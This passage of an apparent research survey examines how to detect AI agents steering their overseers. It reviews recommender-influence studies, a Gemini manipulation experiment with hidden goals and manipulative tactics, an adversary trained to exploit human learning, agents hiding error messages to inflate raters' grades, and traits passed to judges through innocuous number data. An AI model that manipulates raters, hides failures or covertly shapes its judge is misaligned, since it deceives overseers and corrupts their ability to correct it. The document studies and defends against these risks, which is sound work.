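| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so it favours converting Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early preferences and can make the later person miserable |
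| Natural-shifts reward | What the person's would have been under inaction | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step only | Can still reward influence, and limits what the system can do |
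| Privileged reward | One standard that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the standard |
| Unambiguous desirability | That of every person the user could become, all of whom must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The initial reward has this weakness even though it holds a person's standards fixed. A system gains nothing from changing the standards themselves, but it can still be rewarded for outcomes that happen to change them. Suppose Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original wish will encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, although by then he rates every step at −10.

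Retraining on fresh feedback may not help either. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when developers ask what he wants, he will ask for more of them, and the new reward model will reflect that preference. An online reward model would have the same problem if it learned from raters whom the agent had already changed.

Shortening the horizon reduces the incentive for some kinds of influence and increases it for others. Carroll and colleagues analyse a simple class of cases in which the person can undergo one irreversible change. They prove that real-time reward favours causing the change over a long enough horizon if the long-run average reward is higher afterwards. A short horizon can remove this incentive. But clickbait earns a click now and erodes the viewer's trust later, so a one-step recommender will use it and one with a longer horizon may not.

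The paper concludes that all eight notions risk either undesirable influence or excessive caution. Its evidence is a set of small invented examples, which show that each notion can fail but not how often. Developers testing for steering need a baseline to measure how far the overseer has moved, but they can put off deciding which version of the overseer was right, because steering depends on why the influence occurred and not on whether it was good.

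### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022) think the search for a neutral baseline is a mistake. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, they argue that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome changes in preference from unwelcome ones. They approve of penalising the wrong kind of shift but criticise the use of a random recommender to define natural shifts. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that changed this taste would depart from the user's initial preferences and probably from the random baseline, so the 2022 method they criticise would penalise it for a change the user wanted.

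Ashton and Franklin would instead have the recommender learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. People can also care about how their preferences change, and may accept a change caused by a course they signed up for but not one caused by a feed whose purpose was hidden. They propose that a recommender get a user's permission before showing something likely to change their tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers before a film starts. It could also show users its estimate of their tastes and let them correct it.

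This proposal handles the mushroom case well, but it still needs a forecast, because a user can't give permission for a change that the recommender can't predict. The method of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues is designed to make such predictions. The forecast also needs a baseline, so that the user knows how much of the change would happen anyway. The two proposals are therefore more compatible than the researchers' disagreement suggests.

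A more serious difficulty is that a recommender could change users' meta-preferences too, as Ashton and Franklin acknowledge. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But if the system's reward depended on users' permission, the system would gain from making users more willing to give it. Those users would then be overseers too, and testers would have to check whether the system was steering them. Testers could record users' answers before they used the system and compare them with later answers, although a difference might also mean that people had changed their minds for good reasons.

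### Starting from the present

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, avoid asking what people would have been like without a platform. They take people's present behaviour as the baseline and measure how far the platform could move it. For a population U and a set F of actions open to the platform, performative power is

P = the largest value, over actions f in F, of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], summed over all people u in U.

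Here z(u) is data about person u under current conditions, such as what they click on, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the platform took action f. The function dist measures how different the two are. Performative power is therefore the largest average change in this data that the platform could cause with a single action.

In the earlier numerical example, performative power is 1/2 if outputs can range from 0 to 1. It is the same for the myopic and anticipating agents because it depends on what an agent could do, not on what it does.

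Since P is the largest effect of any action, the measured effect of a single action gives a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues show how to get such a bound from existing research on the order in which sites display items:

1. Let z(u) list the probabilities that viewer u will click on each item, and let dist add up the absolute differences between two such lists.
2. Consider the action of swapping the top two items for every viewer.
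3. The swap changes the probability of a click on the item that used to be first. Call the size of the average change β. The total distance includes this change, so it is at least β on average.
4. Assume that what one viewer sees does not affect what another clicks on. An effect measured one viewer at a time then holds when the platform swaps the items for everyone, so P ≥ β.

Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam (2015) found that showing a search advert in the first position instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per impression, or about five clicks per thousand impressions. The absolute increase is small, but it is 21% of the 0.02326 clicks per impression that adverts got in the second position. If each search counts as a separate viewer, then P ≥ 0.0048.

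The bound depends heavily on which action researchers test. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) cites a later experiment in which consistently ranking the top search result lower diverted as much as 66% of its traffic. Neither figure measures changes in people's tastes. A person who clicks on the first advert because it comes first may want the same things afterwards.

Performative power is also useful for separating influence from profit. A company that predicts people's behaviour can improve its results in two ways, by fitting its model to people as they are or by changing people so that they suit the model. Let R(φ, θ) be the average error of model θ on the population as it behaves under the current model, φ. The error after the company deploys θ is

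R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

Ordinary training reduces the first term. The bracketed term is the change in error caused by people's response to the new model, and a platform can benefit from it only by taking that response into account. Hardt and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on how the error varies with the data, the platform can gain at most an amount proportional to its performative power, P. A platform with no performative power therefore has nothing to gain from changing people. A platform with a lot of it might gain, but the theorem gives only an upper limit, and a large P is not evidence that any algorithm has found a way to use that power.

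Performative power leaves out a platform's past influence, which matters for detecting steering. It measures change from people's present behaviour, which already includes the effects of that influence.

### Switching a feed on and off

A field experiment on the social network X shows how much a present-day baseline can miss. X lets users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow and an algorithmic feed, which reorders those posts and adds others. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, *Nature*, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active users in the United States to one feed or the other. They did this without X's cooperation and paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks.

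Some participants had been using the chronological feed before the study and others the algorithmic one, so the design contained two experiments. The researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off for the other 3,759.

Switching on the algorithmic feed moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, users who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. They also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95%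 confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The same index moved 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Undoing the first effect would have required a shift of about 0.12 in the opposite direction. A small sample is not a good explanation, since this group was three times as large as the other.

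Gauthier and colleagues traced part of the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and users who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. Users who switched away from it kept following the accounts they already followed. Because a chronological feed shows posts from every followed account, the algorithm's earlier suggestions still affected what people read after they switched it off. When the researchers compared chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for users they had switched to the algorithm than for users who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout.

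Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were easier to influence than those who had accepted the default. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute. A stronger test would be to switch the algorithm on for a random group of new users and later switch it off for half of them.

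The result changes how to read an earlier study on Meta's platforms. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. The summary of a Niskanen Center podcast episode with Andy Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, cites this and related results as a reason to doubt that the algorithm is to blame for polarisation.

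That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The Meta study only switched the algorithm off, and the X study also found no effect from switching it off. We would expect both results if an algorithm had lasting effects on people who had already used it for years, but also if Meta's algorithm had never had a political effect. The X study doesn't settle which explanation is right for Meta, because it concerns a different company at a different time. As a further clue, Gauthier and colleagues note that political polarisation fell when researchers had people deactivate Facebook altogether in 2018, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed.

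Removing a system therefore does not reveal what it has already changed. If developers removed the anticipating agent in the numerical example and nothing pulled the overseer's weight back, comparing the overseer before and after the removal would show no effect, even though the agent had raised the weight by 1/2. The same problem arises with a reward model whose training set still includes comparisons from a retired agent. The baseline for counterfactual retraining has to be a copy of the overseer from before its first contact with the agent. For human overseers, the baseline has to be people who have not yet used the system.

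This is evidence of influence, but the study did not test whether X's algorithm gained engagement from it. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when users switched to the algorithm, but posts in the algorithmic feed also had several times as many likes as those in the chronological one, and their popularity alone could explain the rise. To show that the algorithm gained from changing opinions, researchers would have to find that users engaged more *because* their opinions had shifted. To show steering, they would also have to find that the algorithm would have ranked posts differently if opinions could not shift. A ranking rule that ignored posts' effect on users' views might also have favored conservative posts.

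### A campaign that retrained the recommender

Users also influence the recommender, which complicates any experiment on a live system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, June 2026) analyses a campaign that a large Chinese short-video platform ran in the spring of 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos urging viewers to go to bed. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group.

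The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. After the platform removed the boost, late-night use remained between 3.6% and 6.9% higher for the next eight weeks.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender having shown some users too little celebrity content, so that it had little chance to learn that they would like it. The boosted videos prompted responses that gave the recommender data it would not otherwise have had. It updated its estimates of those users' interests and kept recommending related material after the campaign.

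Several results support this. The mix of recommendations stayed different for all eight weeks, whereas a novelty effect should have faded once the videos were gone. Categories that had been common in the feeds of celebrity fans tended to gain the most. For example, games rose by 3.9% relative to their usual share, while books fell by 2.4%. Live-stream viewing, which the boosted ranking did not cover, did not change, and neither did app use among people who never opened the app during those hours.

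The researchers inferred the recommender's update from these changes in the feed and did not observe it directly. Celebrity entertainment itself rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than games, which fits awkwardly with that inference. Users also watched a larger share of what the platform recommended in almost every category, which could mean that the recommender had learned to match them better or that the users had changed. Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, so late-night use is estimated to have risen by 93% among people whom the boost actually reached. That is a surprisingly large effect for one video of less than thirty seconds, even with help from the recommender.

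If the explanation is right, testing an overseer inside a running loop could have lasting effects on that loop. For example, testers might show raters unusual answers to see how their judgements change. If those ratings entered the training data, the test could alter the agent and the reward model for weeks. Testers can avoid this by keeping the ratings out of the training data or by working with saved copies of the models. They should also watch for effects that spread from one group to the other. When treated and control users share one recommender, what it learns from the treated group may change what it shows the control group, and the difference between the groups would then misstate the campaign's full effect.

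The platform did benefit here, since app use is its main business measure. But its staff designed the campaign, and the recommender only learned from the responses. According to Luo and colleagues, users had wanted this content all along, so the extra use came from a better estimate of their tastes, not from a change in them. Detecting steering in a live recommender would require a different experiment, closer to the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues. A company would randomly assign new users to two versions of its recommender. One would be rewarded for all later engagement, and the other only for the engagement it would have earned if users' tastes had followed the baseline. If the first version changed its users' tastes more, the likely reason would be that it was rewarded for doing so.

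## Measuring influence on human evaluators

Testers may be able to detect steering of human raters as well as machine overseers, even though they can't read a human rater's parameters or retrain the rater from a saved copy.

Instead of retraining, testers can randomly assign raters to two groups, show one group the agent's outputs and the other a substitute's, and then ask both to grade the same set of answers. On average, the groups differ only in what they saw, so the gap between their grades estimates the agent's effect. If raters also grade the set beforehand, testers can subtract out each person's existing preferences.

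This gives only an average for the group, because nobody can observe how one rater would have graded after seeing something else. It also takes many raters. If each rater gives one verdict and about half approve, the difference in approval rates between two groups of n raters has a standard error of roughly √(0.5/n). For a difference of six percentage points to equal about two standard errors, each group needs 600 raters. For a difference of two points, each needs 5,000.

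### A large experiment on belief change

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine randomized experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic.

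About a third of participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose the policy, and was instructed to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that also had a hidden goal, but the researchers did not instruct it to use these tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges. The control group turned over on-screen cards that also favoured one side.

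The researchers counted people as having changed sides if they started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. They counted people who already agreed or were neutral as having strengthened their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The percentages below come from the study's counts.

| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed sides** | | | |
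| Model told to manipulate | 49% | 65% | 55% |
| Model given only the goal | 46% | 62% | 41% |
| Cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |
| **Strengthened their view** | | | |
| Model told to manipulate | 56% | 49% | 59% |
| Model given only the goal | 55% | 42% | 50% |
| Cards | 47% | 17% | 58% |

Both models beat the cards on policy and finance. In health, the model given only a goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. Participants found the health conversations repetitive and unhelpful, but the health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. A model's measured effect can therefore look weak because the control was persuasive.

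Effects on behaviour were smaller. In the finance experiments, 62% and 60% of those who talked to a model staked part of a real bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read cards. The models also increased the share of people who signed a petition about the policy by five to seven percentage points. The increase in donations, from 12% to about 15%, could be due to chance, and there was no clear effect on behaviour in health.

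A before-and-after comparison is not enough to measure a model's influence. On policy, 46% of the people who opposed the position of the model given only a goal changed sides, and such a comparison would attribute all of those changes to the model. But 31% changed sides after reading a few cards. No group read balanced material or nothing at all, so the study doesn't show how many people would have changed sides anyway.

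Participants in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons of how often they changed their views or acted on them. These comparisons combined results for the models and the cards, so they are not evidence that the models' own effect varied by country. They are still a good reason not to assume that results from one pool of raters will hold for another.

### Manipulative attempts and their success

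Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity to manipulate (how often it uses manipulative tactics) from its efficacy (how often people's beliefs or behaviour change). To measure propensity, they had a language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of those from the other model. Yet the two models' effects on policy views and behaviour did not differ significantly.

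One possible reason is that some tactics put people off. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief, while attacking an out-group and casting doubt on other sources correlated with more. The researchers did not correct these correlations for multiple comparisons, and the causation may run the other way if the model used fear on people who were already resisting it.

Another possible reason is that ordinary arguments accounted for most of the persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues and by Hause Lin and colleagues, in which language models persuaded people mainly by supplying facts and evidence, so a model that argues well may gain little from adding threats.

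Manipulation did seem to help in finance, where the model told to manipulate strengthened more people's views, and in health, where it changed more people's minds. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell whether the tactics explain those differences.

Counting suspicious outputs is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the effect on raters in an overseer test. Neither measurement would establish steering on its own. In this study, the models' goals came from their instructions, and the participants' reactions never affected the models' rewards.

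### An adversary trained on a model of human learning

The closest human counterpart to steering a learner comes from Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained an AI system to influence people's choices over many rounds. Training it on people directly would have taken far too many rounds, so they worked in three steps:

1. Record people doing a task under ordinary conditions, and fit a small neural network that predicts each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had already used such networks to imitate how people learn.
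2. Freeze that network's weights, and use reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it. The network still learns within a session, because its internal state changes after every choice.
3. Run the trained adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the network follows each person's choices and passes its estimate of their state to the adversary.

| Task | What the adversary controlled | People tested | Result |
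|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares, 100 times | Which choices would earn a reward | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target square, against 50% for an even split |
| Press a key for common signals but not for rare ones | When the rare signals appeared | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with random timing |
| Invest money with a partner over ten rounds | How much the partner repaid | 209 with a selfish adversary, 155 with a fair one | The selfish adversary earned more than random repayment did; the fair one left a smaller gap between the players |

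The first task comes from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply reward people whenever they chose the target. It gave them a run of rewards for the target early on, then placed the other square's rewards on rounds when they were unlikely to choose it. People rarely saw those rewards, so they came to expect more rewards from the target.

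In the investment task, the experimenters tripled whatever the person invested, and the adversary decided what share to return. The selfish adversary repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. This is steering in the full sense, because the adversary gave up reward early to change what people learned and profited later. The key-pressing task is a weaker case, because the adversary had no access to the person's responses and probably exploited lapses of attention more than learning.

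Dezfouli and colleagues also swapped the adversaries in the squares task. The adversary trained on the model of human choices led that model to choose the target 76.4% of the time, but led a simulated Q-learning agent to choose it only 55.2% of the time. An adversary trained against Q-learning reached 73.8% against a Q-learning agent and 58.1% against the human model. Each strategy was fitted to one way of learning, which is what testers would look for under the third view. They could similarly check whether a suspect agent's outputs influence the kind of overseer it trained with much more than they influence other learners.

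The experiments show that a machine can learn to steer people by using a model of how they learn, but they provide little evidence about how far an ordinary chatbot could influence its raters. Raters have opinions and professional standards, while the participants had no reason to prefer either square beforehand. The adversary also decided what the participants earned, and an agent does not normally pay its raters. A choice between two squares is far easier to predict than a response to a page of text.

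The method may transfer better than the numerical results. With a fitted model of how raters learn, testers could replay a rater's history with different outputs, much as they would retrain a reward model. They could also compute the shaping term, because software can differentiate through a neural network. But every result would depend on the fitted model. The adversary reached 76.4% against the model and only 70% against people, perhaps because the two groups of participants differed. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that an adversary may push people into situations missing from the original data, where the model predicts poorly.

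A better model of raters might equally reveal more room for influence. Dan and Loewenstein launched a competition to design reward schedules for the squares task. According to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, schedules based on a model of choice called CATIE influenced people more than those based on Q-learning or on psychological principles. An adversary that fails against one model of raters may fail only because that model is wrong.

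### What raters believe the AI did

Raters grade what they think an AI did, which may not be what it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse raters who see only part of the agent's work, such as a log file. In their model, a rater who sees o gives a probability B(s | o) to each course of events s that might lie behind it, and then grades the average value:

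grade of o = Σ B(s | o) · G(s), over all courses of events s.

Here G(s) is the value the rater would give s with full knowledge. Standard RLHF treats the grade as if it were G, so it rewards work that looks good to the rater.

One of the paper's examples is an agent that can hide error messages while installing software. Suppose, for illustration, that a visible failure is worth −2, a hidden failure −3, and leaving the computer alone 0. A log with no error message could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it left the computer alone. A rater who thinks a hidden failure has probability p grades that log −3p. Hiding a failure therefore gets a better grade than showing it when p = 0.2 (−0.6 versus −2), but a worse one when p = 0.8 (−2.4 versus −2).

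Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as the amount by which a grade exceeds the true value, and the underestimation error as the amount by which it falls short. The hidden failure at p = 0.2 has an overestimation error of 2.4. Suppose the policy that looks best to raters is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. They prove that the first policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to the second. In deceptive inflation, it looks better and has a higher average overestimation error. In overjustification, it has a lower underestimation error but does worse work, like a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's results and leaves no time to plan. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

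If developers know what raters believe, they can build those beliefs into the reward model. Lang and colleagues found that this led to the best policy in three of four simple test cases, while standard RLHF never did. In one case, raters who saw a silent log believed there was a 90% chance that an installation had succeeded. Standard RLHF taught the agent to skip the installation, while the version that accounted for this belief taught it to install the software. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was compatible with more than one set of values.

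*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends this to raters who see everything but misunderstand some of it. It distinguishes the features an output has from those the rater believes it has. Suppose a rater values working code at 1 and a security flaw at −2. They miss the flaw in one working program and grade it 1, then notice a similar flaw in another working program and grade it −1. Someone who knew what the rater had noticed could work out both values from the two grades and correct the first grade to −1. Without the second program, the grades would contain no information about how the rater values flaws, and a reward model could learn to favour flawed code.

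The paper also proves that developers don't need to know the rater's exact beliefs. A broader model is enough if it can represent the rater's true values and grades and leaves no ambiguity about the values. The paper suggests using large AI models to supply the features, but this method is untested.

Both papers treat the rater's way of interpreting outputs as fixed, so the errors they describe are not steering. A rater who learns, however, could be steered. Suppose an agent produces many silent logs that later prove harmless, and the rater's p falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The grade for a silent log rises from −2.4 to −0.6, though the rater's values have not changed. The agent can now gain by hiding failures, much as the selfish adversary gained from trust.

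Testers could not tell from grades alone whether raters' beliefs or values had changed. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that nobody can infer both a person's values and how they form judgements without further assumptions. In this example, testers could ask raters how likely they think a hidden failure is.

### Telling good evidence from manipulation

A rater who has seen many correct proofs from an agent should come to trust its proofs more, so a test that counted every change in a rater's beliefs as a fault would penalise good teaching.

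One answer is to look at how the change came about. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as offering relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can weigh, and manipulation as bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. The paper's language-model judge was 95% accurate on clear cases but only 57% accurate on cases chosen to be difficult. In a small check on difficult cases, experts' agreement with the judge scored 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the experts agreed with lay people no more than expected by chance. An agent could also mislead by selecting true facts, without using any of the eight tactics.

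The errors that Lang and colleagues describe suggest that testers could also check whether raters become more accurate. Testers would need tasks with known answers, such as finding planted bugs in programs. The policy debates and invented supplements in the manipulation study had no correct answers.

Overall accuracy can mislead too. Imagine a rater who judges 100 of an agent's answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

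| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure to the agent | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% |
| After exposure to the agent | 78 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 86% |

A rater's overall accuracy can improve even while they accept three times as many wrong answers. An agent that is usually right can cause this just by making raters more lenient. Testers should report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately, and include answers from other sources to see whether raters are lenient only toward this agent.

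Even a careful accuracy test can show only whether the influence improved the rater's judgement, not why it happened. Finding the reason requires a comparison in which the agent cannot gain from changing its raters. The recorded-overseer experiment described earlier makes this comparison for reward models, and developers could run a rough equivalent with people. They would train one agent with a regular group of raters and record everything those raters saw. For each round of a second agent's training, they would recruit new raters and show them what the first group had seen by the same round before asking them to grade the second agent's outputs. As in the original experiment, if the two agents' behaviour differed by more than chance would explain, the first had probably gained from changing its raters. The design would be expensive because it needs new raters every round, and it would work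 only if reading old outputs changes people as much as grading them does.

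## Measuring influence on language-model judges

A language-model judge is easier to study than a human rater because testers can copy it, freeze it and retrain it. They can also read every output before the judge learns from it, which takes less work than retraining. If an agent's influence always left visible traces in its outputs, such as flattery or appeals to the grader, a good filter could catch it and testers wouldn't need to retrain a judge. But outputs may look harmless and still change the judge that learns from them, in which case testers have to examine the judge itself.

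### Judges that favour their own students

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on the judge's own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained models against each other.

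Let W(i, j) be the win rate of model i's student when model j is the judge. The leakage score for two models i and j is

½ · [ (W(i, i) − Aᵢ) / Aᵢ + (W(j, j) − Aⱼ) / Aⱼ ],

where Aᵢ is the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j), and Aⱼ is the average of W(j, j) and W(j, i). If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student only 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. The table gives average scores over two sets of test questions.

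| Models that wrote the training data and judged | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score near zero means that the two judges, GPT-4o and Llama, rated the students alike, which could also happen if both had the same bias.

Judges also favoured students trained by related models. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged instead, and 2.8% with judges from older series. The score also depended on the training method, and was only 5.2% when the students learned from the large models' judgments on pairs of answers rather than from text those models wrote.

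The judges did little better than chance, and sometimes worse, when asked to recognise their own students' answers. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers contained evidence that the judges could not report. Some of that evidence was ordinary style. For the GPT and Gemini pair, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting instead cut it to 9.8%.

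Here the judge influences the student, which is the opposite of an agent changing its overseer. But the result suggests that a judge trained on an agent's outputs could come to favour that agent. Li and colleagues include this case in their definition of related models but did not test it. Testers could check for it with the same score by training two copies of a judge, each on a different agent's outputs, and having both copies compare the agents' answers.

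A positive score would show influence but not steering, because a judge might favour any agent whose writing it had learned from. The effect may also be weaker for a reward model in online RLHF, because when the agent writes both answers in a comparison, any style they share gives neither answer an advantage.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Asking other judges for a second opinion can expose a compromised judge only if the judges make different mistakes. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do.

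The test compares how often two models fail the same question with how often independent models would. For models i and j and T questions, the main index is

(1/T) Σ aₜ · (Yᵢₜ Yⱼₜ − pᵢₜ pⱼₜ), over all questions t.

Y is 1 if the model answers wrongly and 0 otherwise, and p is its probability of failing a question of that difficulty. The weight a is the share of the other models that answered correctly, so a shared failure on an easy question gets more weight. If two models each fail 10% of questions at some level of difficulty, they would both fail the same question 1% of the time if their failures were independent. If they both fail the same question 5% of the time, the excess is 4 percentage points. Another index measures whether two models that fail together choose the same wrong option more often than that option's general popularity would explain.

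Kuai and colleagues found significant dependence among 18 models from six families, both within and across families. For instance, GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to choose the same wrong options. A judge's approval of an answer was also less reliable when the answer came from a model that made similar mistakes. The rank correlation between dependence and unreliable approval was 0.51 for the main index and 0.52 for the other, and both correlations stayed above 0.4 on a separate mathematics test.

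Giving dependent judges less weight raised the accuracy of a three-judge panel from 84.7% under majority voting to 88.2%. However, weighting the judges by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so almost all the gain came from giving more accurate judges more weight.

Testers could measure the dependence between an agent and its overseer before and after the overseer learns from the agent. An increase would not show whether the agent or the overseer had changed, because an agent trained to please its overseer may also pick up the overseer's mistakes. Kuai and colleagues say that their method identifies association, but not its cause. Testers would have to retrain the overseer on another agent's outputs to separate the two explanations.

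### Traits that pass through numbers

Style and shared mistakes are at least visible to someone who knows what to look for. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect called subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
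2. Discard any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student starts as a copy of the same base model and never sees the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student can end up naming cats much more often than before. In the same way, an agent in the teacher's role could change a judge trained to imitate its outputs, using text that no reader would question. The effect may not carry over fully to reward models, because they learn to rank answers rather than imitate them.

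Cloud and colleagues found transfer when teacher and student shared a base model, but not between independently initialised models. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, training a student on the outputs of a teacher with the same starting weights moves the student towards the teacher. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that transfer can occur without a shared base, by comparing students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models.

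| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student's preference exceeded every control's | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

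The risk is therefore highest when developers build an agent and its judge from the same base model. Using a judge from another model family should reduce the risk but would not eliminate it.

### A fragile artefact or a copied direction?

Researchers disagree about why this happens. Nief and colleagues argue that it is an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can contain. In a test with wolves, 9.1% of answers named the animal at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

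The effect also depended on the prompt. The student that named wolves in 50.4% of answers did so when its prompt began with the same standard instruction as in training. Without that instruction, it named them in 12.9%. Testers should therefore examine a judge with the exact prompt used for grading, since a different prompt could hide what the judge has learned.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student copies a single direction in the teacher's internal activations. They call this direction a steering vector, a term that has nothing to do with steering an overseer. To find it, they average the teacher's activations with the instruction to love an animal and subtract the average with a neutral instruction:

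v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

Removing this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers meant that students learned almost nothing about the animal. Adding the direction to a model with no instruction made that model's numbers transmit the preference. The explanation also accounts for cases where transmission failed. Adding the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not make the base model favour those animals, and students did not learn to favour them from numbers either.

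These accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest, because one is mainly about when transfer happens and the other about what the student copies. Nief and colleagues themselves found that, below rank 64, the most important direction in the LoRA correction alone reproduced most of the effect. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences when they trained all the weights.

However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters. They also used plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found insufficient. Calling transfer an artefact is therefore too strong, although this result comes from a much smaller model. Developers can't count on full fine-tuning to protect a judge.

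### Related traits, and images

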